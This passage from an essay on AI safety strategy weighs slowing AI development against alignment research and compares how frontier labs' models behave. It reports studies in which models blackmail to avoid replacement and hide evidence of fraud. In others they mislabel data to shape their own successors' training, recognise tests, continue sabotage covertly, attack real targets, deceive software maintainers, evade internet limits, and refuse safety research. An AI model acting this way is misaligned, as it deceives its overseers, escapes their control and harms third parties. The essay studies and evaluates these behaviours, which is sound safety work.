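The best known early reply to this objection is *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on “buying time”* (Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, 2022). Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful developers. They argued that some measures slow everyone even without such a lead. For instance, if companies stop publishing the discoveries that make models more capable, their followers lose those discoveries too. Outside audits can spread to new companies if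 talented people refuse to work for companies that avoid audits. Larsen and colleagues thought that most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all, so they would accept a somewhat lower chance that a careful company finished first in return for more time to find a solution. Larsen still called the risk of helping less careful developers the strongest argument against buying time.

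A law that applies to every company avoids the problem within one country. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no policy should systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries. If AI research becomes dangerously automated, they want the government to encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want to extend the American lead over China and develop ways to verify an agreement, though they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

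Some critics think a law would favour the wrong companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says companies with large legal teams would write the rules for frontier AI and keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to restrain the officials who could shut AI down. A slowdown is partly meant to keep newcomers out, since every additional competitor shortens the lead. But excluding them would also protect the profits of the companies that propose the slowdown, so legislators have good reason not to let those companies draft the rules.

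An American law would not bind China. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about restraint between countries. He points out that frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage over developers who don't want to slow down. He also thinks political will could change dramatically once AI begins to transform people's lives. If it changes only then, the government may have to negotiate during the months it had hoped to spend on alignment.

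### Research or buying time: one person's choice

Larsen and colleagues wrote mainly for alignment researchers deciding what to work on. They thought that about 80% of these researchers were trying to solve alignment directly, and that only about 50% should be. They thought the rest should buy time, for example by building tests that might lead a company to hold back a dangerous model, demonstrating in real systems the failures that theorists had predicted, or bringing safety researchers together with people at the leading companies.

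Their main argument is that a year's delay gives everyone in the field another year. In the discussion, a commenter called Emrik turned this into a simple rule. Suppose you have n years left to work before transformative AI arrives, there are p alignment researchers of average ability, and you could delay its arrival by m years if you spent your time on that instead. You should try to buy time if

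m × p > n

With 300 researchers and five years left, a person would have to delay AI by only 5/300 of a year, or about six days, to do as much good as in five years of research.

Six days may still be more than one person can manage. A reader replied that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers but 30,000 people making AI more capable. If all 30,000 contribute equally, someone who persuades one of them to stop for the whole five years delays AI by about an hour and a half, and would have to persuade a hundred to delay it by six days. Another reader put the number of people who really mattered at about 30 and 3,000 respectively, which is the same ratio.

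This reply is a good argument against trying to persuade people one at a time, but a weaker one against a test that convinces several companies to stop or a law that binds them all, because these can slow thousands of people at once. Still, a law is harder to pass when more people make their living from what it restricts. A cheap and effective alignment method would meet much less resistance, because companies would have little reason to refuse it.

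Lifland's estimates allow a rough calculation of when campaigning for a waiting period would justify the lost research time. Suppose there are now 1,000 alignment researchers and AI research will be fully automated in a year. A waiting period that delays this by two months would give them about 167 more years of work in total. If ten researchers spent the year campaigning for it, they would need to raise its chance of becoming law by six percentage points to make up for the lost research. A hundred would need to raise it by 60 points. There is therefore a good case for a small group to campaign, but probably not for a tenth of the field, unless they expect a longer delay or think the added months will be unusually productive.

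The large shift that Larsen and colleagues wanted seems to fail by the same reasoning. If the share of researchers working on alignment itself falls from 80% to 50%, and those who leave are of average ability, the remaining time has to grow by 60% to make up the loss, which means a three-year delay if five years are left. They reply that the best alignment researchers may be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the typical one, and that the best should stay. If the people who moved had been doing only 5% of the useful work, a little over three months of delay would be enough.

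Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour of a researcher's time would buy between 1.5 and 5 hours of research of equal quality. That advantage is small for a figure based on so much guesswork. Emrik also noted that a good research idea can make other researchers more productive, which the rule leaves out because it counts only the hours a person works.

Habryka raised the more serious problem that attempts to buy time can bring AI closer. He considered such work one of the best uses of his own life but thought the world would be much worse off if large numbers of people took the advice. People who hear how powerful AGI will be often want to help build it, to have a say in how it is used. Political campaigning also tempts people to exaggerate, and he feared that a community that did little else would lose its ability to think clearly. The multiplier also applies to lost time, so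 a person who accidentally brings AI forward by one week takes a week from each of 300 researchers, or almost six years of work.

Four years later, two LessWrong writers, Herd and cousin_it (2026), took up the same choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until neither wanted to change anything more, and by then they agreed on many points. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, outlines the exchange. cousin_it argues that activism for a slowdown deserves more money than it gets because AI companies move faster than society can respond, and compares such activism to the work of Ralph Nader, who made cars safer without ever working on car technology. Herd thinks broad arguments like this can't settle the question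 because the answer depends on the particular project. The exchange therefore includes some simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates.

They also discuss whether some alignment work does harm by hiding the evidence that AI is misaligned. If developers repair every visible fault, the public sees fewer alarming accidents and has less reason to demand caution. But it would be extremely reckless to refuse to do the work until an accident has frightened people and then try to finish it at the last minute. One suggestion in the exchange is that, ideally, fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff would quit in public protest, along with a larger share of the staff who make models more capable.

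Both writers conclude that people should work on alignment and on slowing AI down, and should build better models for choosing between them. Herd's priority is to find out whether alignment results on today's systems predict anything about superhuman ones. People mostly guess at this now, so any value entered in the spreadsheet for another year of research is also a guess.

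## Whether safety-minded developers produce better-aligned systems

Plan C relies on careful companies building safer systems than their rivals would. The best evidence for this would be independent evaluators consistently finding that careful companies' models are better aligned than equally capable models from rivals. Tests since 2025 have found large differences between models, but a company that does best on one test may do worst on another.

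### Why developers are hard to compare

A model too weak to break into a computer will never do so, however badly its developer trained it, and a very capable model may do harm that its rivals would also have done if they could. Companies also release models at different times, so a gap between two models may only mean that training methods improved between releases.

Companies also differ in how hard they look for failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR, it noticed transcripts that the search had missed, including one that showed a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A company that never searched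 would have had nothing to disclose, so the number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of how its models behave.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could spot a test much more reliably than its predecessors. Anthropic's later model, Mythos Preview, seems to notice even more often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. It did so most in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown.

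A model's ability to recognise tests can make it rank above a safer model. For example, if one company's model would misbehave in 20% of real situations, but recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 10% of tests. A rival's model that misbehaves in 15% of real situations and never recognises a test will misbehave in 15% of tests, so it will look worse even though it is safer. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model may behave worse than it would in real use when it identifies a situation as a likely test in which its actions will hurt nobody.

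### The same tests on different companies' models

Two exercises in 2025 did not show Anthropic's models to be clearly better aligned than its competitors'. In one, Anthropic's researchers put models from several companies in a simulated office where each model was about to be replaced and could try to prevent this by blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%. In the other, that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 to be aligned about as well as its own models, or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help users do harm.

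A broader comparison followed a year later. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran models from six developers through several simulations, three of which produced comparable rates:

- An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. The team counted how often it interfered without permission, and how often it hid what it had done.
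- The founder of a failing start-up asks an agent to help close the company while concealing a payment to himself. The team counted how often the agent altered company records to hide the evidence.
- A model has to label transcripts in which Claude refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label is "non-compliant", but the instructions add that developers will use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse. The team counted false labels.

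| Model | Interfered at all | Interfered secretly | Hid evidence of fraud | Gave false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 25% | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 35% | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 95% | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 15% | 0% | 95% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 40% | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 55% | 5% | 85% | 14% |

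Anthropic's best result is in the fraud case. With only 20 runs per model, Opus 4.8's true rate could be as high as about 24%, but GPT-5.5's is very unlikely to be below 43%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Its worst result is in the labelling test, where the Claude models gave false labels in 62% to 86% of calls. They chose labels for their effect on training. When told that the other label would discourage refusals, Opus 4.8 gave false labels in 3% of calls, down from 74%, although the transcripts were the same. False labels were much less common when the models were offered an explicit way to decline, but Opus 4.8 still gave them in 17% of calls and Sonnet 4.6 in 27%.

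Both results may come from the same trait. A model with strong moral views is less likely to help with a fraud, and perhaps more likely to deceive its developer when it thinks the developer is wrong. A model that covertly influences how its successors are trained takes that decision away from the people responsible for it. This is true even of the Claude models, though many readers will sympathise with them because the refusals they protected concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems. Such interference would be even more dangerous if the model's moral views were mistaken.

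Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies. They searched for failures by adjusting the scenarios to particular models until something went wrong, so a low failure rate may only mean that they never found the scenario that would have made that model fail. Every transcript in the labelling test showed Claude refusing, and other Claude models may be especially likely to defend those refusals. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, but results this unflattering to Claude don't suggest that they were protecting it.

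Models from the same company also differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Claude Opus 4.6 hid evidence of the fraud in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in one. Because models from one developer can differ this much, knowing who developed a model is weak evidence about how it will behave.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found some evidence that developers' choices matter. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI looked for rule-breaking in its tests of models' hacking skills. Every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI concluded that how a company trains a model, including its alignment training, has a large effect. This supports Amodei's view that the odds depend on what developers do, but it doesn't show that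 the developers who worry most make the best choices.

### The British government's tests

AISI has also tested whether models sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The team confirmed no sabotage by any of the models, though two of the Claude models often refused to do the work.

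A later Claude model, Mythos Preview, did worse in tests that AISI reported in April 2026. The tests started models partway through a task in which they appeared to have already begun sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about it privately while presenting its work as harmless. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why the models differ.

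The most widely reported result came from an accident in late July, when AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks and some of the agents went on to target real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived its maintainers. They rejected the code, and AISI found no real damage.

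The ratio of 17 to two exaggerates the difference, because a single run could include several actions and Mythos 5 had more runs. Mythos 5 broke the limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, chance would produce a result this favourable to Sol only about 2% of the time. The difference is probably real, unless Mythos 5 happened to get more of the faulty tasks, whose instructions ruled out the only intended solution.

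The test was unusual in that AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and given them internet access, and OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use it. OpenAI's models also behaved badly elsewhere that month. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an internal research model similar in scale to Sol, so Sol's good result with AISI is a poor guide to the company's models in general.

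A month before the AISI test, Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Mythos 5 that the model behaved in a more aligned way than other developers' models. That may have been true in the tests Anthropic ran, but it now accepts that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in its own incidents. It also withdrew part of its first explanation, given in July, that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the targets were real.

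#### Whether newer models are better

Anthropic then built a simulated version of its most serious incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In October, Anthropic and AISI published analyses of the July test, and XenoSpectrum reports that both found that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic thinks better alignment training may be the reason. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were more careful because they recognised the test.

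Anthropic has some evidence for its explanation. When it added more alignment exercises to training, models became less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. However, whenever the newer models acted harmfully in the simulation, they first said that they were in a simulation. Since they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% figure implies for the real world.

OpenAI announced in September that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. But later that month, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off for the test.

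OpenAI also has data to support its claim. It simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks like those its staff give to models, and says Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the totals as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. The Russian news site The Insider reported that in another OpenAI test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of cases and Astra never did.

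Both findings could be correct. In the simulated office work, serious flags were rare for both models, about one in every 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. AISI created a situation in which breaking the rules would help the model succeed. Astra may behave better in everyday work and worse when breaking the rules would help it reach a difficult goal. It may also have learned to avoid conduct resembling the Hugging Face attack without learning the general rule. For the danger that Plan C addresses, behaviour under temptation matters more than everyday behaviour. Because Astra recognises about half of its tests, Rodriguez doesn't trust OpenAI's description of it as the world's most aligned model.

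### Grading the companies

For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, governance and planning for existential dangers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

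Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic also led in five of the six categories, although the panel criticised its military work. No company received an A in any category, and the panel called the industry's preparations for existential dangers entirely inadequate.

The index matches the companies' reputations better than the behavioural tests do, but its experts graded policies, organisation and openness rather than how models behave. They relied mostly on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. A company can publish an excellent safety plan and still train a model that behaves recklessly. Companies that disclose less also look worse, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Tegmark's institute also has a position in the debate, since he wants superintelligence prohibited for now.

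The grades suggest that a founder's fear of AI is not enough to make a company careful. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, yet xAI ranks below Meta, which has never been known for such fears. xAI's model also did very badly in the fraud simulation, though it interfered with the approved experiment less often than most models did. Google's results vary widely between Gemini models. Lynch and colleagues tested no Meta model, so we can't compare Meta's grade with its models' behaviour in their tests.

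### Promises under pressure

Plan C requires a careful company to stop even when stopping would put it at a disadvantage, but companies have weakened their promises to do so. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the index's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently relaxed or dropped the danger levels at which they had said they would halt development. They called this "moving the goalposts".

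Anthropic's change matters most to this argument. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a large lead gives up relatively little by pausing. But Plan C requires companies to keep working on safety until a rival has almost caught up, and at that point the new policy gives Anthropic a reason to continue development.

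Similar reasoning underlies OpenAI's rule that it may relax some safeguards if a rival doesn't use them. If every company has such a rule, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

Both companies have still made real sacrifices. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Mowshowitz quotes its announcement that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It resumed only after cutting those models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks and halted hacking tests by outside partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*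 (2026).

These pauses all followed accidents or signs of danger. A company that cared only about its customers and its legal position might also stop for a few weeks after its agents broke into other organisations. No incident prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay in November, so it is better evidence of unusual concern, though the delay was small.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, was probably more expensive. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond its instructions without asking. By this measure OpenAI, which many supporters of Plan C want Anthropic to beat, showed considerable restraint. But paying customers would notice these faults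 too, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve the model.

Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that is rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response. OpenAI may have fixed the faults that kept GPT-6.1 back, but outsiders will find it hard to confirm this from test results because GPT-6.2 shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 did.

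### Whether it matters who does the research

If rivals soon adopt the alignment methods that others publish, it matters less which company employs the researchers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example of such a method. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed people pairs of short clips, asked which looked better, and trained a program to predict the answers and reward the robot accordingly. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI also used the method for ChatGPT, released that November, and Anthropic, Google and Meta used versions of it for their own chatbots.

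A competitor also used *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and then a model, instead of people, judges which answers follow the principles best. Two years later, DeepSeek, which received an F for safety in the ranking where Anthropic came first, wrote in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 that it had used this approach, with V3 judging its own answers.

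These cases support Amodei's belief that competitors copy useful safety work. But both methods made the models better products, and human feedback helped turn language models into the chatbots that set off the race. Competitors would have much less reason to copy a method that only reduced the risk of catastrophe and made the model slower or more expensive. A competitor can also copy a method without copying its purpose, for example by writing different principles for the model to follow.

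Methods for finding faults can also spread. Anthropic published Petri, a program that uses one AI model to test another in simulated conversations, and Lynch and colleagues used it on all six developers' models. AISI built on Petri to make its own tool for more realistic tests. This shows that a government has adopted the method, but not that Anthropic's competitors use it to check their own models.

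Developers who use the same alignment techniques may also share the weaknesses of those techniques. Developers increasingly combine several imperfect techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions. Suppose a company uses three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. All three fail together only 0.1% of the time if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same fault defeats all three. If every developer relies on the same few techniques, a careful company may apply them more thoroughly and still fail for the same reason as everyone else.

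#### Inside and outside the companies

Researchers inside a company can do work that outsiders usually can't. To investigate its incidents, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence, studied the model's internal activity, and searched its training records for a cause. University researchers normally work with the public version of a commercial model or with open models, whose internals anyone can study. AISI often gets access to models before release, but it couldn't see the full written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for its research on cheating.

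Outside access also depends on the company's consent. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers a wide range of transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both agree. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

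Insiders and outsiders have caught different problems. AISI's July test found more severe misbehaviour than Anthropic's own checks had predicted, while OpenAI's staff noticed Astra doing poor work on safety research. Anthropic could then look for causes in its training, which AISI could not have done alone. So alignment needs some researchers with inside access, but they don't all have to be employees. Much of the work needs no special access, since very few published safety results have depended on a frontier model. AISI has helped raise £27 million for alignment research and announced 60 funded projects in February 2026.

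#### How much company research concerns safety

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to estimate how the share of companies' published research that concerns safety changed over time. He had a language model classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index by their titles. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

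This conclusion goes beyond what the data can support, as Finke partly admits. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety papers on a separate alignment blog, which the count left out. Another said DeepMind's share looks low because it publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. Anthropic's share could also have fallen simply because it began announcing more products.

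The largest problem is that companies do not publish most of their work on making frontier models more capable. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 180 others in a year, and publishes all of the safety work but only 18 of the other projects. Safety makes up 53% of its publications but 10% of its research. If a competitor completes 40 safety projects and 160 others, and publishes all of the safety work and half of the rest, safety makes up only 33% of its publications, even though it is 20% of its research, twice the first company's share.

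Finke suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help a little. The share of staff time and computing power spent on safety would be much more informative, and outside evaluators working inside a company could check it, but it would still measure only effort. One of Finke's readers argued that the share hardly matters, because none of the companies is doing safety work that could prevent human extinction. Someone who agrees would see no advantage in the company with the largest safety team, and might prefer that the company had no safety team at all, on the grounds that the team makes dangerous work look responsible.
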